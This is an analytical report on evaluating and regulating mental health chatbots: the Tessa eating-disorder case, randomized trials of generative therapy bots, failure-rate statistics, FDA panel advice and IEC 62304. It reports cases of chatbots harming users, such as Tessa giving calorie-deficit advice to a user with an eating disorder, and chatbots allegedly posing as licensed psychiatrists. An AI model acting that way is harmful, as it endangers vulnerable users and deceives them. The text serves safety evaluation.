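The failures were almost certainly not independent. They came up when people asked about weight, which is what Tessa's intended users worry about. The designers had used a questionnaire to select women with weight concerns. Conason told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and it still recommended a "safe daily calorie deficit". For a user like the one she was playing, the relevant rate is the share of questions about weight that get answers like this, and nobody has published it.

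Unusual use that weekend could have pushed the average up. Traffic rose by 600 percent, and according to Cass many visitors were testing Tessa with questions about dieting. Thompson also said that some 5,200 earlier users had made no complaints to NEDA, but NEDA had forwarded a complaint from Ostroff seven months before. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence anyway, since a person with an eating disorder may welcome diet tips.

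A low failure rate is less reassuring when each failure can do serious harm. Advice to lose one to two pounds a week is ordinary for many people who need to lose weight for their health. But for someone with an eating disorder, treatment means learning to stop relying on external rules such as calorie counts, the public health researcher Kendrin Sonneville told The New York Times. The head of another eating disorder charity said its helpline had taken calls from people whom Tessa had badly upset.

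### Trial evidence belongs to one version

The eight conversations may have been much the same in May 2023 as in the trial, in which case the trial is still evidence about them. No trial participant received a generated answer, so the trial provides no evidence about those answers. Sharp and colleagues say more generally that results from a rule-based chatbot may not carry over to an AI chatbot, or from an AI chatbot to its next upgrade.

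The researchers had tested Tessa without the feature that apparently failed, which later writing sometimes overlooks. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary, treats the case as proof that flaws can occur even after validation in randomized trials, which is true in general but not shown by this case.

The upgrade also changed the behavior that had limited the damage Tessa could do. The tested version apologized when a user asked a question outside its script, but Cass's feature made it answer instead. Users had found the apologies annoying, and Chan and colleagues treated them as Tessa's main limitation. However, the apologies also meant that someone who asked for a diet plan would not get one.

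Rauws said that Cass's feature drew on authoritative sources and added disclaimers, such as a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. Neither precaution gave much protection in this case. An authoritative source on weight loss could well recommend a moderate calorie deficit, so an answer could match its source and still be wrong for NEDA's visitors, which in software testing is a failure of validation.

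### Who could have stopped the change

Cass knew of the change. It could have left the feature off for Tessa, or asked the people who wrote the program. Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development by 2023, and she seems to have learned of the feature only from Maxwell's screenshots. In WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023), she said she then suspected "a feature turned on".

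NEDA could have demanded a say over changes before launch, although it was using the service for free and may have had little leverage. If Rauws is right about early 2023, NEDA also had a warning, because it saw an answer that broke its guidelines months before Maxwell did. Anyone who believed that Tessa was a closed system should have asked how it could produce that answer.

Branley-Bell, Feiner and Prossnegg (2024), in *Ethical Implications of AI-Powered Chatbots*, place the main responsibility on the organization that deployed Tessa. They do so partly on the assumption that NEDA introduced the changes, which NEDA denies. Based on the published facts, Cass had the first and best chance to prevent the harm, and NEDA had a later chance. The paper is more persuasive about the designers, who often cannot monitor a product once their research funding ends.

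The designers had warned about this kind of problem. In January 2020, a system-wide reminder broke the command that let users unsubscribe, so Chan and colleagues advised teams to record every change and to keep reading transcripts even after a program was final.

A one-page change record might have been enough if it had stated that Tessa could now write its own answers, named the people who would read them, and been signed by someone who knew about eating disorders. That person would probably have asked what Tessa now said about dieting.

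A simple automatic check would also have worked, without anyone having to judge whether the advice was harmful. Before the upgrade, the script contained the sentences Tessa was supposed to send. A program could have compared each outgoing message with that approved text, allowing for details such as the user's name, and flagged the first one that did not match.

Cass could have judged that by replaying the questions that users had asked during development and adding some about losing weight. Reading transcripts would have been slower and would have found a bad answer only after a user had received it, but it was feasible. The original reviewers each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month in two hours or less, so one person could have read the whole weekend's messages in about 11 hours.

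A newer model would need the same tests. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) reports that some general-purpose models gave unsafe advice in response to most risky requests about eating disorders, and that none responded safely every time. Some developers have kept using scripts. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based chatbot that is now in use in both countries.

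### Was Tessa a medical device?

Tessa was apparently never regulated as a medical device. NEDA promoted it as a "wellness chatbot", and the public accounts of the case mention no FDA review. In a paper for its 2025 advisory panel, the FDA noted that most commercial mental health apps are likewise sold as consumer wellness products, without its review or authorization.

Tessa's purpose, however, suggests that it was a device, since the legal definition includes products meant to prevent disease. Body Positive's designers built it to prevent eating disorders and tested whether it did. Even so, the FDA might have chosen not to enforce its rules, as it does for some low-risk software.

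Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that many chatbot developers use the wellness label deliberately to avoid device rules. Nothing in the reporting suggests that NEDA had this motive, but the label still kept Tessa outside those rules. A device maker would have had to assess and test the upgrade before releasing it, and might have needed new permission from the FDA. Cass, NEDA and the universities would also have had to settle which of them was the maker, and so responsible for the finished product.

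## Therapy chatbots without a script: clinical trials and the FDA panel of 2025

Tessa's weight-loss advice apparently came from a generative feature that no trial had covered. In 2025, two research teams published randomized trials of therapy chatbots that generated replies by design. Staff read every generated reply in both trials, and neither trial was large enough to measure rare harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that researchers had seldom studied the safety of earlier chatbots, largely because scripts rarely produce unexpected replies.

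### Therabot and its human readers

Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the history that Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, gave the panel. His team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models' replies were unsafe or ineffective. The team then had experts write example dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy and trained Therabot on those.

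Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. They used Meta ads to recruit 210 adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

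After four weeks, average PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial on the research blog The Mental Elf. The 3.5-point difference is a better estimate of Therabot's effect than the full 6.1-point drop, because people on the waiting list improved without it. By week eight the difference was 3.7 points. At four weeks, anxiety had fallen 0.84 standard deviations more with Therabot, which researchers usually call a large effect, but the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.38 to 1.30. The result for weight concerns was similar (0.82).

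Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and about 27 percent were also getting other treatment. People who answer an ad for an AI therapist may be unusually open to one. Like Tessa's trial, this one compared the chatbot only with a waiting list.

Staff read all of the messages in near real time, but only after Therabot had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. A classifier also checked for signs of a crisis. When it found any, according to Crisis Now, Therabot continued the conversation, a flashing button offered a direct connection to crisis lines or 911, and a staff member called or texted the person.

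Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in all. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. The rate sounds much worse when given per participant, at about one correction for every eight participants.

So the trial tested Therabot together with the people monitoring it. It cannot show how those 28 situations would have ended if nobody had been reading the conversations, and a company with a million users could not easily afford the same monitoring.

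### A generative Woebot against a scripted one

Campellone, Flom and colleagues, all from Woebot Health, randomly assigned 81 adults to a partly generative version of the company's chatbot and 79 to the usual scripted one for two weeks in October 2023 (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, 2025). Because both groups used a Woebot chatbot, the trial isolates the effect of the generated text better than a comparison with a waiting list would.

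No participant had direct access to the language model. Each typed message first went through a classifier that checked for dangerous language. If the classifier flagged a message, Woebot offered a list of helplines and did not send the message to the model that composed replies. Another classifier caught off-topic messages. The prompt included instructions not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language. Microsoft, which hosted the model, filtered both the prompt and the reply for harmful content, and Woebot's own software then checked the reply for banned words and correct formatting.

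The generative and scripted versions of Woebot scored about the same on user satisfaction and on users' sense of a bond with the chatbot. The generative version was better at summarizing users' problems, with users confirming its summary 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the scripted version. Only 34 percent of the scripted group correctly identified which version they had.

After the trial, two team members read each of the 2,207 generated replies. None of the replies broke the rules against diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers, but four were undesirable in other ways. Three were in Spanish, to one user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth case, a user had said only that they felt hungover, and the chatbot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

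That reply counted as a pass, although a clinician might object to sending it to someone with a drinking problem. The 100 percent success rate therefore means only that no reply broke a listed rule, not that every reply was suitable. Generated text was also a small part of the product. Users in the generative group averaged 267 exchanges with Woebot, but the model wrote only about 27 replies per user.

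### The 3/n bound

A clean record of 2,207 replies limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, just as 1,000 clean test conversations ruled out rates above about 3 in 1,000 in the earlier chest-pain example. The same calculation works for any number of replies n, provided that each has the same chance p of failing, whatever happens to the others. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that solves this equation:

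(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a test of n conversations or replies would find no failures less than one time in twenty if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n. For example, 300 conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 percent. For Woebot's 2,207 replies, the bound is 0.14 percent, or about 1 in 740. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trial cannot show that.

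| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations needed with no failures | Conversations needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product. If each of Woebot's 1.5 million users had one conversation and 1 in 10,000 went badly wrong, that would be 150 people. A trial of Woebot's size would probably miss the problem, because at that failure rate there is an 80 percent chance that 2,207 replies contain no failures.

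### When conversations are not independent

The bound assumes that each reply is independent and equally likely to go wrong. Replies to the same person rarely fit this assumption, because a user's vocabulary, worries and language stay the same, so whatever causes one bad reply is likely to cause another. In Woebot's trial, for example, three of the four undesirable replies went to one user in one session.

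Survey statisticians correct for this by working out an effective sample size. If each user receives m replies, the n replies carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's replies are. At ρ = 0, knowing that one reply failed tells you nothing about that user's other replies. At ρ = 1, all of a user's replies pass or fail together, so each user counts only once. Woebot's trial had about 27 replies per user:

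| ρ | Effective number of replies | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | about 610 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 81 | 3.7% |

If no failures occur in a trial, we cannot tell which row applies, because estimating ρ requires seeing whether failures cluster. A cautious maker would therefore recruit more people instead of collecting more messages from each. In the worst case, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 users.

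Campellone and colleagues also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, so the bound does not cover them. The exclusion was a reasonable precaution, but it removed some of the people for whom a bad reply matters most. Even without such exclusions, dangerous conversations are rare. If 1 in 100 involves a suicidal user, then 30,000 conversations include 300 of these, and even if no failures are seen, the chatbot could still be failing 1 percent of suicidal users.

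Testers can write thousands of simulated crises instead. Woebot's team did something similar on a small scale before its trial, with testers playing 42 invented characters. Simulations make up for the shortage of real cases, but the bound then applies to invented patients, who may be more articulate or more predictable than real ones.

Changing the model also breaks the assumption. Suppose a chatbot has 20,000 conversations without a failure, its supplier updates the foundation model, and it then has 10,000 more, also without a failure. Only those last 10,000 tested the new version, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. All 30,000 would have lowered that limit to 1 in 10,000. The maker could count the earlier conversations only if it had good reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behavior, which is usually what the test was meant to determine.

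Replaying the old conversations through the new model fairly tests only its first reply. After that, the recorded user is answering what the old model wrote, and the new model may have written something else. Reusing test conversations can also mislead. If a maker runs 300 conversations, finds two failures, rewrites the prompt and runs the same 300 again, a clean result may show only that the new prompt handles those two conversations.

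### The larger trials of 2026

Several trials published in 2026 were much larger. For *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Half the women got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI agent using CBT techniques with a mood diary and guided exercises. The other half waited six months for it.

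Over those six months, mental health improved 0.29 standard deviations more among the women with access. They were 35 percent more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, which counts against the worry that such apps keep people away from human care. Most soon stopped using the app. The share using it fell from 82 percent in the first week to 10 percent by week 26, and total use averaged about four hours. The benefits lasted anyway, perhaps because the women kept up habits they had learned early.

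For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations, so they looked for harm in the outcomes. About 10 percent of the women without access to the app had severe depression, and the rate was 2.7 percentage points lower among those with access. Severe anxiety fell as well. This is good evidence that the app did not make large numbers of women worse.

The trial is weaker evidence about harms to small numbers of users. Among the 982 women with access, a drop of 2.7 percentage points is about 27 fewer severe cases. That could mean the app helped 27 women and harmed none, or helped 37 and harmed 10. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has a 91 percent chance of not occurring at all in a group this size. If something the agent wrote did make one woman severely depressed, her case would look the same as those of the many women who became severely depressed for other reasons.

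Finding her would mean reading her conversation. Woebot's researchers could do that, but their trial was too small and short to show much about outcomes. Angelucci and colleagues could measure outcomes well but had no transcripts. Therabot's team had transcripts and could measure outcomes well for 106 people.

In April 2026, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues published another large trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic*, which randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to an AI platform, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety scores fell 2.17 points more with the AI platform than with group therapy, and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, so it was not a demanding comparison. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

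This platform, Kai.ai, also had a human support team on call around the clock, which received an alert when the system detected acute risk, according to a news release on EurekAlert!. Shoshani is the company's chief psychologist, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that giving new and expectant mothers a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, also reports no benefit, possibly from the same trial.

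The frequency of harm remains unknown. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a commentator's blog post, describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of language model chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but could not say how often problems such as hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) occur or how much they affect users.

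### The FDA's hypothetical chatbot

The FDA has twice asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, how to judge generative devices. The first meeting, in November 2024, covered generative devices of all kinds. In its briefing paper, the FDA conceded it would be "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" before release and suggested that monitoring after release would have to make up for some of what testing missed.

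The paper also warned that generative devices might not qualify for 510(k), the most common route to market. Under 510(k), the FDA clears a device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A generative therapy chatbot with the same purpose as a scripted predicate would not be equivalent if it raised different questions about safety. Its maker might then need the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

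The second meeting, on November 6, 2025, was about mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product that the agency gave the panel to discuss, a prescription chatbot, built on a language model, that conducts therapy with adults who have major depression and no therapist. The hypothetical patient is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software.

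The panel saw benefits, especially for people in rural areas or on long waiting lists. It also wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly to check for physical causes such as a metabolic disorder. The clinician would also agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. Members suggested a one-tap help button, similar to the one in a scripted chatbot.

On evidence, they wanted comparisons stronger than a waiting list, trials that exclude as few people as possible, and measures of daily functioning as well as symptom scores. They also asked for the rate of false negatives, meaning how often the chatbot misses a person in danger. For versions without a clinician, they added that independent investigators should run the trials, and for a substantial time. The four positive trials meet these standards only in part:

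| | Therabot | Generative Woebot | Mindsurf | Kai.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Waiting list | Scripted version | Access after six months | Group therapy and waiting list |
| Length, including follow-up | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 months | About 6 months |
| Researchers | Its developers | Its maker's staff | Independent economists | Led by the company's chief psychologist |

The panel advised that monitoring after release should track the same outcomes as the trials, including symptoms, how much patients use the chatbot, and whether its performance drifts as the model changes. The prescriber should be able to see how the patient is using the chatbot, and patients and clinicians should have a clear way to report harm. Members also worried about scope creep, in which a chatbot for depression gradually starts handling other problems.

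Speakers disagreed about who should do this checking. Jacobson thought developers should keep testing their own products while the FDA audits how they do it. Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted makers to open their chatbots to outside researchers, who could run simulated crises at any time. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the FDA should examine drift before authorizing a device instead of leaving it to later studies. That would be hard to do fully, because a maker cannot test a model that its supplier has not yet released. But the maker could show before authorization how it would detect a change and switch the chatbot off.

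The panel first asked that the label state clearly that the chatbot is not a human therapist. It also wanted the label to cover who can prescribe the chatbot, what it is for, its limits, crisis contacts, privacy, the risks of overuse and the evidence that it works. Several members wanted the label to name the foundation model, which would let a doctor see whether the version on sale uses the same model as the version in the trial.

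Labels and reminders have limits. Brooke Trainum of the APA told the panel that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a panel member, said reminders alone cannot stop people from trusting a machine too much, so regulators may have to restrict what these systems do.

### Without a prescription, without a clinician, for minors

The FDA then asked how the panel's advice would change if the maker wanted to sell the chatbot more widely. Each new version would remove a safeguard or add a more vulnerable group of users, though the software itself might hardly change.

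| Version | Panel's view | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for adults already diagnosed with depression | Conceivable only for mild cases | Results as good as under supervision, a way to confirm the diagnosis, long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression with no clinician | Substantially riskier | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials, a way to stop or get help when unsure |
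| The same, for several conditions involving sadness | The riskiest of the three | A very high standard of evidence, several kinds of assessment, long-term research |
| Prescription, for people aged 21 or younger | Much riskier than for adults | Large pediatric trials, designs for each age group, continuous oversight by a clinician |

The second row is the largest step. In the prescription version, a doctor has already ruled out other illnesses and judged how severe the depression is. Without the doctor, the chatbot has to do both from what the patient types, and the panel did not think current AI could do so reliably. A patient whose low mood comes from a thyroid disorder could have many pleasant conversations with the chatbot and never get the right treatment, and a reviewer checking its replies one at a time might pass them all.

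Panel members were strongly uncomfortable with any version that minors could use without a clinician. They also asked whether it would be fair, to adults as well as minors, if poorer patients ended up with chatbots while others continued to see human clinicians.

Jacobson objected to rules that tie a chatbot to one diagnosis or require a prescription. He argued that many patients have several conditions at once, and that millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots for support without any oversight. But Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, said that chatbots for major depression should not be available over the counter because of the risk of suicide, and that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings. Both arguments have some force, but Jacobson's supports making supervised chatbots easy to get more than it supports removing the supervision.

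### The wellness boundary

The panel's advice matters only for chatbots that the FDA reviews as medical devices, and the agency's general wellness policy leaves many mental health chatbots outside that review. Under the policy, which the FDA updated in January 2026, it does not review low-risk products that promise only general benefits, such as relaxation or help with everyday stress. A company needs clinical evidence to claim that its chatbot treats depression, but it can often avoid review, and may not need any such evidence, if it claims only that the chatbot helps with everyday stress.

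Ash, a consumer app from Slingshot AI, is a wellness product that helps people with stress and relationships. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the company, told the 2025 panel that generative wellness apps can remain low-risk under the existing rules. When a panel member asked how Slingshot keeps wellness apart from medicine, Hull said the app repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose and that they should use it alongside professional care.

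Zuckerman replied in effect that the two categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. This is a particular difficulty for generative chatbots, because a scripted stress program can offer only stress exercises, whatever its users are going through, while a generative one will usually try to answer whatever they type. The notices state what the company intends but do not control who uses the app or what they ask it.

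The Mexican trial offers some support to both sides. Mindsurf, a well-being app that costs about a dollar per user per month at scale, helped women whom the health system mostly does not reach. Requiring years of trials first could have kept it from them. But 62 percent of the women without access had at least moderate depression, which shows that people with clinical symptoms will sign up for a well-being app. The figure doesn't describe the app's ordinary customers, because the researchers deliberately recruited women in distress.

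When the panel met in November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none used generative AI for mental health. In mid-2026 the law firm Steptoe wrote that the FDA had still not authorized any AI device for mental health, although the agency had by then cleared a diabetes app that uses a language model to converse with patients.

Some states have acted ahead of the FDA. Steptoe notes that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and that Rhode Island followed in June 2026. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, for practicing medicine without a license. The state alleges that some of the chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid license number. If so, the medical claims were in generated text, and a regulator would not find them by reading the company's advertising.

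## IEC 62304: the software lifecycle standard applied to an agent

A trial can show how well one version of a chatbot worked, but the maker also needs guidance on how to build the next version and fix faults without causing new ones. Makers of medical device software get much of that guidance from IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2006 and amended in 2015. The standard's text, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), gives maintenance the same weight as development because many incidents in the field are related to servicing, including unsuitable updates. Tessa's upgrade was a similar case, although Tessa wasn't a regulated device.

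A maker complies by carrying out the processes that apply to its software and keeping records for an auditor to inspect, but it can organize the work however it likes. Compliance is voluntary in Europe, but a maker that doesn't follow the standard must show in some other way that its software meets the law, according to Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), a guide by experts from industry and notified bodies. Notified bodies then judge that evidence against the standard.

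The rest of this example is invented. A company wants to sell an agent that advises people who have missed a tablet. When a user types "forgot my pill this morning, what now?", the agent looks up the user's prescriptions, retrieves the medicine's leaflet and writes a reply. It can also move the next reminder. The company wrote the prompt, the tools and an output filter, but it rents the language model, which runs on the supplier's servers.

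### The safety class and a failure probability of 1

The company first has to assign its software a safety class, which determines how much of the standard applies. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, describes the three classes as amended in 2015:

| Class | Worst result of a software failure | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or only an acceptable risk | Planning, requirements, system tests, release, maintenance, configuration management, problem resolution |
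| B | Injury, but not serious injury | The same, plus architecture and tests of units and their integration |
| C | Serious injury or death | The same, plus a detailed design |

Software is class C until someone classifies it. The standard's classes are separate from legal device classes, such as the FDA's Classes I to III, and Team-NB notes that they have no fixed mapping to the European device classes.

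The company has to start from class C because the agent might treat a weekly medicine as a daily one. Some of the agent's users take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. For many other medicines, a wrong answer about one missed tablet does little damage.

The maker can't argue for a lower class on the grounds that such mistakes are rare, because when it sets the class it must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. According to the 2006 edition, this was because experts did not agree on how to estimate the probability of a software failure. That edition's wording led some people to apply the assumption to the whole risk analysis. The 2015 amendment limits it to setting the class, according to a Johner Institute article on software defects.

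A failure still has to pass through several steps before anyone gets hurt. Suppose that half of the patients whom the agent told to take methotrexate daily would do so, and that one in five of those would come to serious harm. If the failure is certain, the probability of serious harm is:

1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

That is 1 in 10, which is clearly unacceptable and puts the software in class C. If the company can show that the agent makes this mistake in only 1 of 10,000 conversations about methotrexate, the probability of harm falls to 1 in 100,000. The company may use that figure in its risk analysis, but not to set the class. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* warns that makers often misread the standard by treating the harm itself as certain, forgetting that a patient may notice the mistake or tolerate the extra dose.

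The assumption suits conventional software. BSI's *Medical device software*, a guide to software risk, points out that software doesn't wear out and fail at random like a pump. A faulty line of code fails whenever its triggering conditions occur, and nobody knows in advance how often that will be. The guide therefore advises makers to focus on finding possible faults, and usually to judge the risk by severity alone.

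A language model that samples its output can give a good reply and a dangerous one to the same message, so testers can estimate a failure rate by sending that message many times. This makes the second calculation more realistic than it would be for conventional software, although the estimate applies only to the messages and the version they tested.

The company could lower the class by adding a safeguard outside the software. A pharmacist who approves every reply before the patient sees it would count if the company could show that the check works. That may be hard, since someone who approves hundreds of nearly identical replies a day may stop reading them properly. A second, independent system on its own hardware could also count. The agent's output filter would not count because it belongs to the same software system, though it may still reduce the risk. Staff who read replies after the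 patient has received them, as Therabot's did, would not help much because the patient might already have taken the tablet.

### Why "gives safe advice" has no complete test

The company next writes down what the software must do. "The agent gives safe advice about missed tablets" describes the goal well, but no tester could ever finish checking it. The company needs narrower requirements that a reply can clearly pass or fail. Each of them leaves gaps:

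| Requirement | How the agent could meet it and still do harm |
|---|---|
| It asks which medicine the user missed if the user hasn't said | The user names the wrong one, and the agent doesn't check the prescription |
| Its advice agrees with the leaflet | The user vomited after taking the tablet, and the leaflet doesn't cover that |
| It never advises a double dose | It advises one tablet now and the next in an hour |
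| It gives the poison helpline's number to anyone who reports an overdose | The user writes "I've been a bit generous with them lately", and the agent doesn't treat this as a report |

The company should add a requirement for each gap. Writing these requirements forces pharmacists and engineers to agree on what counts as a wrong answer, which they might otherwise discover only after a complaint. But there is no clear point at which the list is complete, and an agent that meets every requirement may still give dangerous advice in a situation nobody listed.

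A script can also contain a bad reply that no requirement forbids, but a clinician can read the whole script and notice it. Reviewers of the tablet agent can read only a sample of its replies, so they are less likely to come across one.

System tests check the finished software against these requirements. For the agent, each test produces a failure rate rather than a pass or fail. If the agent never advises a double dose in 3,000 independent conversations, then by the rule of three its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided that real users write like the testers. The company therefore has to decide in advance what failure rate it will accept for each requirement. Makers of conventional software rarely need to do this, because they can normally expect every planned test to pass.

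### Architecture, units and a rule that can be tested

For class C software, the maker also documents the architecture, designs each unit in detail and tests the units before testing the whole. A unit is a component the maker doesn't divide further.

Testing each unit separately works for much of the agent. One unit might calculate how late a tablet is and apply the rule for that medicine. If the rule is to take the tablet when it is less than 12 hours late and otherwise skip it, a tester can try 11 hours 59 minutes, exactly 12 hours, and 12 hours 1 minute. With three such tests for each of 200 medicines, a computer can run all 600 in seconds. If one fails, the engineer knows which unit to check.

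The language model has billions of parameters, and no identifiable group of them contains "the methotrexate rule" for an engineer to review. The company can treat the whole model as a single unit, but then a unit test amounts to asking it questions, which the system tests already do.

The usual measures of thorough testing, such as statement coverage (the share of the program's lines that the tests have run), don't help much either. The Johner Institute cites a study of open-source projects in which tests with 80 percent coverage could be expected to find about 70 percent of the defects. The institute suggests that new software should fail in no more than 1 in 100 uses if its makers built it carefully and tested it with close to 100 percent coverage. But a neural network runs essentially the same code for every token, whatever the subject, so a short chat about the weather could run nearly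 every line without testing what the agent knows about methotrexate.

A better approach is to keep the most dangerous decision away from the model. The model could work out which medicine the user means and when the tablet was due, and the tested rule could then determine whether the user should take it or skip it. UpDoc, a conversational agent built around a fixed dose calculator and tested under IEC 62304, takes a similar approach. The software should also show the rule's answer in a sentence written by a pharmacist, because if the model rephrases "skip the missed tablet", it may produce "you can skip it, or take it now if you prefer".

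The standard encourages this kind of separation by letting a maker give components different safety classes if it can justify their independence. Running the components on separate hardware is a particularly strong argument for independence. The whole system still takes the highest class of any component.

The model can still cause harm despite the separation. If it confuses two medicines with similar names, the rule will give the answer for the wrong one. The agent could ask the user to confirm the medicine, as Woebot did with its guesses, but a user who has mixed up the names may confirm the mistake. The design also makes the agent less useful. It would tell someone who vomited after taking a tablet to ask a pharmacist, when a good generated reply might have helped at once.

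### The foundation model as software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for software that was not developed for the medical device or that lacks adequate records of its development. Most medical software contains some SOUP. Team-NB gives general-purpose operating systems and network software as examples, and a rented language model seems to fit because it was not developed for the device either.

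The label matters because makers have a heavier duty when they outsource part of the development. Team-NB explains that a contractor who writes software for a device must follow the relevant processes and produce the documents the standard requires. A company that hired a contractor to train a model specifically for missed tablets would have to obtain those documents, whereas the supplier of a general-purpose model never agreed to produce them.

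OpenRegulatory's *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)*, a template for device makers, lists what the company must do instead. In every safety class, it has to identify each SOUP component. In classes B and C, it must also specify what the component must do and what hardware and software it needs, consider how a failure could lead to a hazardous situation, and review the list of known anomalies.

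Treating the model as SOUP (software of unknown provenance) solves, in principle, the problem that it has no software units to inspect. The company treats the model as a sealed component, writes down its requirements for it and tests whether it meets them. This approach is reasonable for a library that sorts dates, but less reassuring when the SOUP does the clinically important work, such as composing the advice.

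The list of known anomalies is also much less useful when the component is a language model. A database supplier might report that version 4.2 sorts dates wrongly in leap years. The device maker can check whether its product sorts dates, then avoid the fault or install the correction. The supplier of a language model may report that the model sometimes invents facts and tends to agree with users. These warnings are true and worth having, but the device maker can't learn from them which messages cause the problem or how often it occurs. The task listed in OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents* covers only published lists, so the device maker has no list to evaluate if the supplier doesn't publish one.

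The company would do better to build its own list from its tests. An entry might read "treated a weekly medicine as daily in 3 of 400 conversations in Spanish, and in none of 400 in English", with the dates and versions. Unlike the supplier's general warnings, such an entry would help the company decide whether to release the agent in Spanish.

A version number is also less informative for a hosted model. The standard defines a configuration item as an item under control that the maker can uniquely identify at a given point. A name such as "large model, latest" does not uniquely identify a model, because the supplier can attach it to a new one at any time. A dated version is better, but the date may cover only the parameters, leaving the supplier free to change its filters or hardware, either of which can alter replies.

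The company can't verify the version of a hosted model for itself. For a software library on its own computers, it can calculate a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes the file. It has no file for a hosted model, so it can only ask the same questions again and compare the answers. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent, the company would need about 2,300 independent conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

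An open model would solve the problem of identity, because the company could store the parameters, calculate their checksum and keep the same version for as long as it liked. The company would then have to run and secure the model itself, and it would still need its own list of anomalies.

### Change control for prompts and tools

Configuration management means knowing exactly which items make up each release. Christian Kaestner is helping to draft the standard's next edition. In a webinar recorded in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, he said that makers must control whatever they need to recreate the software, which may include the compiler and the test tools.

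For an agent, configuration management under IEC 62304 covers the prompt, tool descriptions, leaflets, filter settings and temperature, as well as the ordinary code. Most of these are text files, and engineers have long had good tools for storing every version of a text file and recording who changed it and why, so this part of the standard needs very little adaptation. The exception is the hosted model, because the company can't recreate an old release once the supplier has retired the model version that release used.

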